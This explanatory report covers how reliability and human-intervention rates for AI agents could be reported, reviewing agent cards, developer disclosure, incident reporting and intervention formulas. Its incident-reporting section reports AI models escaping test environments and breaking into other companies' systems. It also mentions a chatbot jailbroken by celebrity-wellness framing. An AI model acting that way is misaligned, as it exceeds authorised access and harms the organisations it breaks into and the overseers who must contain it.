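# Standardised reliability reporting for AI agents, including human intervention rates

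## What a reliability report on an AI agent is

A reliability report on an AI agent is a short document in a fixed format that describes how dependably one version of the agent does its work and how much of that work people had to approve, correct or finish. No common format exists yet. The nearest precedent is the model card, a one- or two-page description of a machine-learning model and its test results. But an agent includes more than its model, and a model card leaves out much of what goes wrong with agents and what people do about it.

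### What an agent is

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. Of the two AI companies they quote, OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. In this report, an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a payment form. Under this definition, a system that finds another flight and changes the booking is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to change a flight.

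Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides a system's "agenticness" into four components. One of them, independent execution, is the extent to which the system reliably achieves its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. Under this definition, describing how agentic a system is includes describing how much human help it needs.

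Shavit and colleagues also separate the parties who shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer connects it to tools, writes its standing instructions and builds the interface. The user sets the particular goal. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI developed GPT-4 and ran the infrastructure, an application developer built the app and supplied the email template for invitations, and a customer specified the meetings. If such an assistant invites the wrong people, a score for GPT-4 would not show whether the model misread a name, the template was poor or the customer was vague.

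Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes a similar division into four layers: model, harness, tools and environment. (Harness is another word for scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.) Researchers can measure how much the scaffold matters by changing it while keeping the model fixed. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and found that the scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the prediction failed.

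The size of the effect varies widely. *AgencyBench* (2026) records a 20.5% gain for Claude 4.5 Opus in Anthropic's own scaffold compared with a general one, but only a 1.3% gain for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, though the interval around the lower figure runs from almost zero to 0.577. Scaffolds also change how an agent reaches its answer. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 21% in another scaffold, where it far more often read the answer off a picture of a figure.

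Permissions and users make up the rest. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that agents on the same model can behave differently under different operating rules, and people also use the same product in opposite ways. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. In 41% of the sessions the agent wrote practically all the code that went into the project, and in 25% the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for explanation, debugging and similar help. The way people use agents also changes over time. Anthropic has found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one, and suggests that users' growing trust is one of the causes.

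### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card after a series of failures that were discovered only once products were in use, including commercial face recognition systems that could not detect the face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini. The template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Model details include the version, so that readers can match known bugs to the right release. Intended use also covers uses for which the model is unfit, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The quantitative analyses break results down by group and condition, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people.

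Meta, the owner of Instagram, found this too narrow for its products. As Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains, the same image classifier may be used in one system that flags harmful content and another that recommends posts, and a card for the classifier describes neither system. A system card describes the whole system of models and other parts. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposes a card that opens with a diagram and the current version, links to the model cards of the component models, and can summarise the performance of parts that are not machine learning, such as human reviewers.

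AI companies now use "system card" for the long test report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas of pre-deployment evaluation, from cyber capabilities to model welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes agents to some extent, because OpenAI ran the same model in two harnesses, its coding agent Codex and an always-on assistant called dots. Each harness has its own policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. On a set of deliberately hard workplace cases, severe misbehaviour was similarly rare in both, at 0.84% with dots.

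Even so, neither kind of card was designed to answer three questions that matter for agents. The first is what happens when the agent attempts the same task again. Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples are classifiers, one for smiles and one for toxic comments, which return a single label. An agent takes many steps, and Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over a long sequence. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Yet according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment.

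Another gap is what happens after release. Procope and colleagues listed maintenance as a weakness of system cards, because developers keep retraining and replacing the component models while people update the cards largely by hand. The Astra card's change log has six entries from its first month. They record revised explanations, corrected values for one health benchmark and new appendices on further products, but nothing about how Astra performed for its users.

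Anthropic's card includes monitoring of the model's use inside the company, but no heading in its table of contents concerns how often a person had to step in. Leaving this out can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because a session can end well when a person has worked hard to correct the agent. In Baumann and colleagues' data, an AI judge gave 87.5% of the coding sessions a success rating of 50 or more out of 100, yet users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These users were early adopters who chose to share their logs, so the rates may not carry over to others.

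### Why an average success rate is not reliability

Suppose two agents handle refunds for an airline and each succeeds on 90% of its tasks. The first fails on all foreign-currency refunds, which make up a tenth of its work, and on nothing else. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any refund.

If each agent handles the same ordinary refund five times, the first succeeds every time, while the second has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of succeeding all five times. The agents differ even more in how much supervision they need. Out of 1,000 refunds, the airline can send the 100 foreign ones to its staff and let the first agent handle the other 900 alone. It can't predict which refunds the second agent will get wrong, so unless something else reveals the failures, staff must check all 1,000 to find the 100 bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on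 a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended.

The first agent's advantage depends on somebody having found the pattern and on the mix of work staying the same. If foreign refunds rise to 30% of the total, its success rate drops to 70% while the other agent's stays at 90%.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser and colleagues took these four properties from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics. A consistent agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. A robust one copes with a rephrased request or a failed tool, a predictable one gives warning when it is likely to be wrong, and a safe one does little damage when it fails. An agent that never failed would also be reliable,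 but two agents that sometimes fail can have equal accuracy and still differ in reliability as much as the two in the example.

### Kinds of human intervention

A human intervention is anything a person does during a task to approve, correct, interrupt or take over an agent's work, or to answer the agent's questions. Fixing the result afterwards is not strictly an intervention, but a report that left it out would omit much of the work people do.

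| Kind | What the person does | What it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it | Intended oversight if the person allows it; often a fault if the person refuses |
| Answer | Replies to a question from the agent | Often intended; a fault if the agent already had the information |
| Correction | Tells the agent that a step or result is wrong | Usually a fault, unless the instructions were incomplete |
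| Interruption | Stops the agent in the middle of its work | A fault, a precaution or a change of mind |
| Takeover | Does part or all of the remaining task by hand | Often a fault; sometimes a precaution or a planned handover |
| Repair | Rewrites or discards the result afterwards | Usually a fault, and easy to miss in a record of the task itself |

Approval is the clearest case of an intervention that may be a sign of good design. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, makes it a high-severity requirement that actions with real-world effect either wait for a person's approval or have some other limit that prevents serious harm. An agent that sent payments with no approval and no other limit would have a lower intervention rate but a worse design. Questions from the agent may also be desirable. Shavit and colleagues recommend training agents to ask when they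 are unsure what the user wants, while Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop to ask, so more questions could well improve those agents. What counts as normal also depends on the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its five levels by the user's role, and the same click can be routine in one role and a sign of trouble in another.

The reason for a correction or takeover matters more than the act itself. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others had asked for toothpaste and only remembered that they cared about the brand when they saw the agent choosing, and some took over to prevent a mistake they could not undo. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a project to translate programs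 from C to Rust, people intervened 29 times. Counting all 29 as agent failures would be badly misleading, because 17 clarified the task or the way of working and only six corrected an agent that had gone off track.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of intervention as success. Shavit and colleagues worry that people who must approve many actions quickly will approve them without real scrutiny. Baumann and colleagues' coding data may show something similar. Where the agent wrote practically everything, 65.0% of its code survived into the finished work, against 55.9% where developer and agent wrote it together. That could mean better code or less scrutiny, and the researchers decline to say which. But the agent-written sessions also introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, which is a reason not to take the higher survival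 rate as a good sign.

### Three demands on a standard report

Each metric needs a definition that states what counts as an event and what the exposure is, meaning the amount of work over which events are counted. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, where the hours are the exposure. In the translation project, the agents raised 125 requests for help, of which other software resolved 96 and people resolved 29. There were therefore more than four times as many requests as human interventions, and the rate for either would also depend on whether the count is divided by programs, hours or steps. Interventions also differ in how much effort they require. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts them into six levels of mental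 effort, the lowest of which requires little beyond monitoring and one decision about when the AI should resume.

The measurements need to be repeated over time and across versions. Rabanser and colleagues ask for several runs of each task and for fresh tests at regular intervals, because databases move and data formats change, which can make an agent worse even if its own code stays the same. A new version needs the same test as the old one. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores in its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with those in this one, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. When it wants to compare models, it prints figures for the older models alongside those for the new models.

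Finally, the report must describe the deployment it measured: the model and scaffold, the tools and permissions, the mix of tasks, and whether a person reviewed each result before it took effect. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for an agent card that would cover part of this. It would be a model card for the whole agent and would record its tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Readers who want to judge the underlying model need results from several scaffolds, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends. For someone deciding whether to use a particular agent, the scaffold is part of what is being tested, and a figure from a different scaffold may be off by as much as Starace's 28 points.

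## Agent cards and what developers disclose now

Several groups have drafted cards that describe a whole agent, not just the model inside it. Templates from Exgentic (an agent-evaluation project), a 2025 workshop paper and the US Department of Energy have no place for an intervention rate. They differ in how they treat failures, earlier versions and dates. Most developers of widely used agents publish little about how they tested them.

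### Three templates

Two agents can reach the same benchmark score and still differ greatly in what they cost and how they fail. Exgentic gives this as the reason for its template, *Agent Cards*, a text file in two parts. A machine-readable header holds the agent's name, version, developers and licence, its framework and code repository, the models it uses and some search tags. Seven sections for human readers follow: agent details, architecture, models, supported environments, evaluation results, limitations, and instructions for running the agent. The architecture section covers planning, memory, tools and error recovery, so it describes much of the scaffold.

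Two of these sections cover failures. The evaluation results include measured failures alongside performance and cost, while the limitations section lists known ways of failing and situations the agent does not support. The outline doesn't define a failure, so one developer could report the share of runs that crashed and another a few anecdotes, and both would have followed the template. The header gives the current version, but the outline has no entry for dates or earlier versions. To find out whether version 1.3 fails less often than version 1.2, a reader would need the old card, which the developer may not have kept.

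*Agent Cards* (Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy, 2025), a workshop paper for the Mexican AI conference MICAI, presents a template for agents that are already in operation. Most of its thirteen rows describe what the agent is and what it connects to, but four could carry information about reliability, including those for monitoring, known limitations and evaluation. The monitoring row is for metrics that the operator logs, such as error rate. Known limitations include sources of inconsistent behaviour, such as an outside service whose responses vary. The evaluation row has room for benchmark results, the date of the last test and a policy on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

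The versioning row is the most useful of the four. It lists the release date, the versions of outside software and a hash of the agent's prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. If two cards show the same version number but different prompt hashes, somebody has changed the prompt without announcing a new version.

This template covers human involvement only as policy. The communication row covers rules for approvals and for handing work over, and the governance row covers approval checkpoints. In the filled-in example, a tax assistant called TaxBot may draft an email to a client or open a support ticket alone, but it needs approval to submit a tax return or change a client's profile. The card doesn't report how often staff refuse a return. TaxBot's performance figures are targets: a hallucination rate below 1%, citation coverage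 of at least 95% and a median first response in under 30 seconds. The card, last updated on 10 October 2025, gives no measured results.

The Department of Energy (DOE) made its agent card template for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI. According to DOE's *Transformational AI and Data*, the card documents what the agent does, who provides it, how to call it, its skills and tools, its inputs and outputs, its authentication requirements and its runtime details, along with intended uses, limitations and safety considerations. The card should help researchers and other agents judge whether an agent suits a task. DOE's description of its model card, on the same page, includes how developers evaluated the model and how it performed, but its description of the agent card mentions neither. Agent cards need this information more, because an agent can fail in every way its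 model can and in other ways too.

DOE may still fill the gap. Its *Agent Card Template* promises more documentation soon and warns that the examples may not reflect the latest version. DOE's dataset card is further along, with a technical report, versioned templates and a plug-in that validates cards. DOE's *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science* recommends building cards in phases and capturing information automatically where possible. For datasets, DOE already supplies an AI tool that inspects the data and its documentation and fills in the card.

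A fourth kind of "agent card" is a file that one agent reads to learn what another can do and how to reach it. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different makers can communicate. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, default input and output formats, and skills. Optional fields include the provider, a link to documentation, security schemes and a digital signature. None of these fields concerns performance, so a company can truthfully state that its agent has an agent card without having published anything about how often the agent fails.

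| Template | Intervention rate | Failure data | Version history | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exgentic's *Agent Cards* | No field | Yes, beside scores and costs | Current version only | None listed |
| Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy | No field; approval rules only | Error rate as a logged metric; known limitations | Current release, with hashes that expose changes | Release and last test |
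| DOE | None listed | Limitations only | None listed | None listed |
| A2A Agent Card | No field | No field | Current version only | None listed |

### What governance staff ask for

Templates reflect what their designers thought readers would want. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten of those readers, all practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

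The practitioners interviewed worried most about losing track of their agents. Employees without technical training can now build agents with simple tools, and some companies have thousands of agents that nobody monitors. Almost all the practitioners therefore wanted an inventory first, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. An agent card would add each agent's developer, risk assessment, inputs, outputs, abilities and expected behaviour, along with the tools and other agents it interacts with. The practitioners also wanted maps of which agents depend on which, to see what else would break if one failed.

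They were interested in permissions because an agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who made it. One governance professional in healthcare described how someone with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who has no such access, and the colleague could then view the records through the agent.

In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails one of those ratings. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical. This figure excludes executives who rated oversight as critical, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

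No interviewee in the published results asked for a failure rate or an intervention rate. Much of this is probably due to who was interviewed. People who govern agents are accountable for leaks and unauthorised actions, so they want to know what an agent can access and who is responsible for it. A manager choosing between two booking agents would have more reason to ask how often each one needs human intervention.

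Some of the practitioners' other requests would still produce raw data for such a rate. They wanted traces of each decision an agent makes while it runs, a record of the permissions in force at that moment, and a way to stop an agent that drifts from its goal. A log with that much detail could also record each approval, refusal and emergency stop. Elsayed and Jones propose that governance platforms generate agent cards automatically and keep adding results from live evaluations. The proposal suits their employer, Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but it also addresses a weakness of manually written cards.

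### Keeping a card current

An agent's prompt can change at any time, so a card that someone must remember to edit will soon be wrong. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) of the software company Red Hat propose treating the card as part of the software. Their Hazard-Aware System Card starts from a schema, a machine-readable list of what the card must contain and in what form.

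Whenever developers build and deploy a new version, scripts collect the card's values from the company's existing records. The model's version and test results come from a model registry, hosting details from deployment files, filter settings from the guardrail configuration, and known hazards from the bug tracker. Software then checks the card against the schema, signs it digitally, labels it with the release number and turns it into a readable page.

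Once the card has a fixed structure, other software can act on it. A company could automatically block a release if its card has no security contact or lists a hazard but no mitigation. Buyers could put cards from two vendors on the same dashboard, which is very hard with today's mixture of PDFs and web pages.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary health chatbot. Its card lists the first release on 1 February 2025 and a faster version 1.2 on 15 June. Users then discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, and engineers tighten a filter and change the chatbot's instructions. Version 1.3 follows on 23 July, with a changelog entry that lists the hazard, the fix and the affected components.

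A changelog like this would make an intervention rate much easier to interpret. If users began correcting the chatbot more often in the last week of July, the new filter would be an obvious possible cause. But even a tidy log can have gaps. This one jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2 and links to an incident report that only people inside the company can open.

The pipeline cannot currently produce an intervention rate because none of its sources records how people used the system. Version 1.3, for example, also cannot have an intervention rate on the day it comes out, because the rate depends on use after release. Developers would have to connect the card to usage records and update it on a schedule, perhaps monthly, as well as at each release.

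Automation has other limits. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the issuer may have signed a wrong number. Vendors also decide how much to disclose, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues list the system's agentic architecture as optional. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but it leaves much of an agent's scaffold out of the required disclosure, and Starace's experiments showed how much the scaffold can matter. The Red Hat team also concedes that hazard numbers could overlap, because each company would assign its own until a central body exists.

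### The runs behind a score

Even a card that is kept up to date may contain a score that only its developer can interpret. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 72 correctly, gets 18 wrong and crashes on the other 10. For these same runs, a developer who counts crashes as failures reports 72%, while one who discards them reports 72 out of 90, or 80%.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) looked for choices of this kind in 50 popular code repositories that researchers use to train and evaluate models and agents. A rollout is the record of one run: what the agent saw, what it did, how its surroundings changed and how the run ended. None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. Of the 51 entries in the audit (one repository counts twice because two of its parts behave differently), 31 dropped failures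 with no visible count, 11 included them in the score without any indication and nine logged them somewhere else.

They also documented 37 cases in which two codebases would give different values for the same evidence. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's. The model's weights were identical, and the gap came from how the code worded the questions and extracted the answers. In other cases, the values for resource use differed. Two conventions for counting text that a model has already processed differed by a factor of two, which would distort any comparison of what agents cost to run.

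A line or two of code accounts for some of these differences. When the software cannot read an AI judge's verdict, OpenAI's Evals library in some cases assigns a fixed score, whereas Inspect AI, a library from the UK's AI safety institute, shows the error for each sample by default. A researcher who uses either tool adopts its convention, perhaps without knowing there was a choice.

A rollout card publishes the evidence together with the choices. It has four parts:

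- the record of each run, including the task, the agent's actions, the files it produced, timing and failures;
- a registry of the rules that turned those records into scores;
- a "drops manifest", which lists what each score ignored or excluded;
- a statement of any limits on release, such as redactions or licences.

The drops manifest is the least familiar part. For example, a rule might use only the final status of each run and ignore how long each action took. Its score would still be a good measure of success, but readers who care about speed would see from the manifest that they need the full record.

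Masters and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first reanalysed four partial sets of records that other researchers had released, calculating results that the original reports had left out. In data from GAP, a test of tool safety, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls. In the records of COPRA, a theorem-proving agent, longer searches were associated with fewer successful proofs.

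Then they kept the outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule. On τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places depending on the grader. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3%, a difference of 20.9 percentage points and the largest in this experiment. That gap comes from different definitions of a medal and a pass, which should be expected to give different numbers, but it is still a good reason to print the definition. The swap on τ-bench is more worrying, because a buyer's choice of model would depend on which ranking they saw.

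Masters and colleagues argue that lost records of agent experiments cannot in practice be recovered. Researchers could in principle repeat the experiments, but this is slow and expensive. Companies change their models and interfaces, and Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating the most advanced models has grown 3- to 18-fold a year.

Intervention rates depend on the same kinds of choices. If a person stepped in on 18 of 100 attempts, the rate is 18%, but it is 20% if the 10 attempts that crashed are excluded. Readers may also disagree about whether to count approvals or only takeovers. The rollout record already stores messages, actions and their results, and researchers can add fields. A developer could therefore log every approval, answer or takeover as an event and let readers recalculate the rate using their own definition.

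Privacy is the main obstacle to publishing records of real use, because they contain real customers rather than the invented ones in benchmark runs. The format lets publishers redact or restrict records, or give only a description where nothing else is possible, as long as they state what is missing and why. Masters and colleagues have released 21 examples, but they built and tested the format on research benchmarks, and no company has yet used it to show how people worked with an agent in daily use.

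### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) is the best survey of current disclosure. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, useful for general tasks, able to act with limited supervision, and either popular or made by a significant company. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Five work mainly through a browser or by operating a computer or phone, and thirteen automate business processes.

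For each agent, the team tried to fill 45 fields from public websites, documentation, papers and demonstrations. Seven of the researchers annotated the agents, and at least one other person checked every entry. The team did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

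The team found information for 1,123 of the 1,350 fields (83%), but the entries average 14 words. Many of the gaps are in areas where a buyer would most want information. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, eight for each product, 135 (56%) were empty. Business agents were missing 66% of these fields, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, and the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one.

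Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. The team found no internal safety test results for 25 agents. Developers reported capability benchmark scores for nine agents, so some chose to publish what their agents could do but little about what might go wrong.

Developers did not consistently disclose more about their more autonomous agents. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Perplexity's browser agent Comet reached levels 4 to 5, the highest in the index, yet the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it, no outside testing and no benchmark results. ChatGPT Agent, which ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase,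 had its own system card. Developer size predicts disclosure better than agent autonomy does, since the fullest reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

These findings describe public documents as of 31 December 2025. Companies have since released new agents and cards, including the GPT-6 Astra card, so the exact counts are out of date. The reason for the low response rate is also unclear. A company may not have replied because it had nothing to add, or because no one there was responsible for answering emails from academics.

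Staufer and colleagues describe six categories, and none of the fields they name covers reliability in use. The closest ones concern control: the agent's level of autonomy, which actions need approval, what users can monitor and how they can stop the agent. These fields describe opportunities to intervene, which differ so much between agents that a reader would need this information to interpret any intervention rate. Command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at logins and payments. Users of Comet and of Browser Use's agent cannot take part in a task once it has started, so both agents could have almost no recorded interventions during a task however badly they performed.

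A single product can contain the same contrast. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business build agents whose actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a database changes can run without approval. One company might approve every step its Breeze agents take while another approves none, so a single intervention rate for Breeze would mix the two.

Customers often cannot compile the figures themselves either. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, and six provide summaries. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or tell users only when they reach a limit.

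Certificates do not make up for this. The team found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Common ones include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects data, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages AI. An auditor can confirm that a company has controls without measuring how often its agent makes mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel. Even when an agent has been tested, the public may learn little from it. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results.

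The index also shows that the field is far from a common format. Staufer and colleagues call their own entries agent cards and write that no comparable framework for documenting agents exists beyond the two editions of the index. But the example card from Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy predates the index's cut-off by almost three months.

### Incident reports

A different approach is to collect reports when something goes badly wrong. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 members including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, opened its draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to public comment. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would gather confidential reports of security incidents, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The draft followed incidents in which models from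 OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. One of the victims, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, helped write the draft.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would have to report it regardless of intent, even if the operator believed the target was a simulation. Members would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

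The draft has a series of deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send a first confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on the remedy | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. Without them, the exchange would miss many of the incidents it was designed for. Members would take a legal risk because the draft has no safe harbour rule to protect them from the consequences of what they disclose. According to Axios, the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. An Nvidia vice president told Axios that there had been very little pushback, though Nvidia is one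 of the proposal's sponsors.

Members would also report certain near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and notes that experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable part of the exchange. Unlike a successful break-in, which makes the news, an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary leaves no public trace, and other companies may be running an agent that will try the same thing.

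Near misses are also very hard to count consistently. Whether an event could have caused harm is a matter of judgement, and companies that watch their agents closely will find more near misses. Reports could rise because agents have become more dangerous or because companies have started looking for these events.

SAFE's counts would not be rates either. Suppose one company's agents carry out 6 million tasks in three months and the company reports 12 incidents, while another's carry out 300,000 tasks and it reports three. The first company has four times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per million tasks, compared with 10 per million for the second. Without the number of tasks, a newspaper would wrongly rank the first company as worse.

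Aviation solved this problem by recording how much planes fly as well as how often they have accidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, the safety researcher who launched the AI Incident Database, says customers trust flying because the government knows how safe it is "on a per mile basis". SAFE was also inspired by aviation, but by NASA's confidential reporting system, which is meant to learn from individual events. The evidence that Axios lists from the draft would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but it doesn't include how much work the agents did without incident.

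If members added that figure, SAFE could produce rates for serious security failures, but it would still not cover ordinary unreliability. An agent that needed human correction on every second task would have no recorded incidents as long as it never accessed a system without authorisation.

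## Formulas for counting human intervention

Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring how much human help an agent needs. The formulas differ in what counts as an intervention and in the denominator, so the same work can produce very different figures.

Suppose an agent attempts 10 tasks of 20 steps each. It completes six without help, two with one intervention each and one with four. It fails the last task despite two interventions. The totals are 200 steps, eight interventions and nine successes.

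| Measure | Formula | Unit | Purpose | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy Index | 1 − (interventions ÷ steps) | Share of steps | Compare how independently agents work | 0.96 |
| Human-in-the-loop load | Interventions on successful tasks, added up | Interventions | Compare how much approval work agents create | 6 |
| TCR@k (task completion rate) | Tasks completed with at most k interventions ÷ all tasks | Share of tasks | See how success depends on help | 60% for k = 0, 80% for k = 1, 90% for k = 4 |
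| Mandatory intervention rate | Required approvals ÷ consequential decisions | Approvals per decision | See how often work must stop for a person | 4%, if two interventions were required approvals and there were 50 such decisions |
| Consultation rate | Tasks in which the agent asks for help ÷ all tasks | Share of tasks | Track who makes the decisions | 40%, if the agent asked for help each time |

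### Interventions per step

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Writer, proposes eleven metrics for comparing agents. One of them, the Autonomy Index, is one minus the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps. When tasks are long, the index can be high even if people often have to step in. For example, an agent can score 0.96 when people had to step in on four tasks out of ten. An agent that never asks for help can score 1.0 while failing every task, so the index means little without a success rate.

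A step is also an arbitrary unit. If a software update starts logging each step as two, such as typing text and then pressing enter, the example has 400 steps and the index rises to 0.98, though the agent needed just as much human help. AlShikh and colleagues guard against this by having independent reviewers divide each task into steps using a standard rubric. That's feasible for a study, but a company with millions of tasks will probably count whatever its software logs.

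The paper's appendix calculates the index for each task and averages the results, with a weight of 1 for tasks of up to five steps, 1.5 for six to 15 steps and 2 for longer tasks. Suppose an agent needs one intervention in a five-step task and one in a 45-step task. Pooling all the steps gives an index of 0.96, a simple average of the two tasks gives 0.89, and an average using the appendix's weights gives 0.92. Readers can't compare developers' indexes without knowing which method each developer used.

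The index also counts all interventions equally, although the appendix sorts them into requests for clarification, corrections of errors and required approvals. A sensible question therefore lowers the score as much as a mistake that somebody had to fix, and a developer could raise the score by training the agent to guess instead of asking. Publishing the three counts separately would avoid this and require no new data.

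Nobody has yet shown how the index behaves with real agents. AlShikh and colleagues simulated 3,000 tasks after assigning each type of agent its typical performance. Their "hybrid" agent scored 0.93 and their tool-heavy agent 0.85, but these figures mostly reflect what the researchers assumed.

Other formulas measure how much of the work people do. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, defines a Human Intervention Rate as the human share of all steps. If each of the eight interventions in the example took one step, on top of the agent's 200, the rate would be 8 out of 208, or 3.8%. If one were instead a 30-step takeover, the rate would be 15.6%, while the Autonomy Index would still be 0.96. The benchmark treats the rate as a measure of the human effort used, because more human involvement doesn't necessarily improve the results.

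*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* measures both the frequency and the intensity of human intervention. It defines an intervention as one unbroken period in which the person is in control. Frequency is the number of such periods divided by all actions, and intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. If the user takes over once for ten steps of a 30-step run, the frequency is 3.3% and the intensity is 0.50. If the user instead makes three separate clicks, the frequency rises to 10% but the intensity falls to 0.11. A company could therefore make either run look better by choosing which figure to publish.

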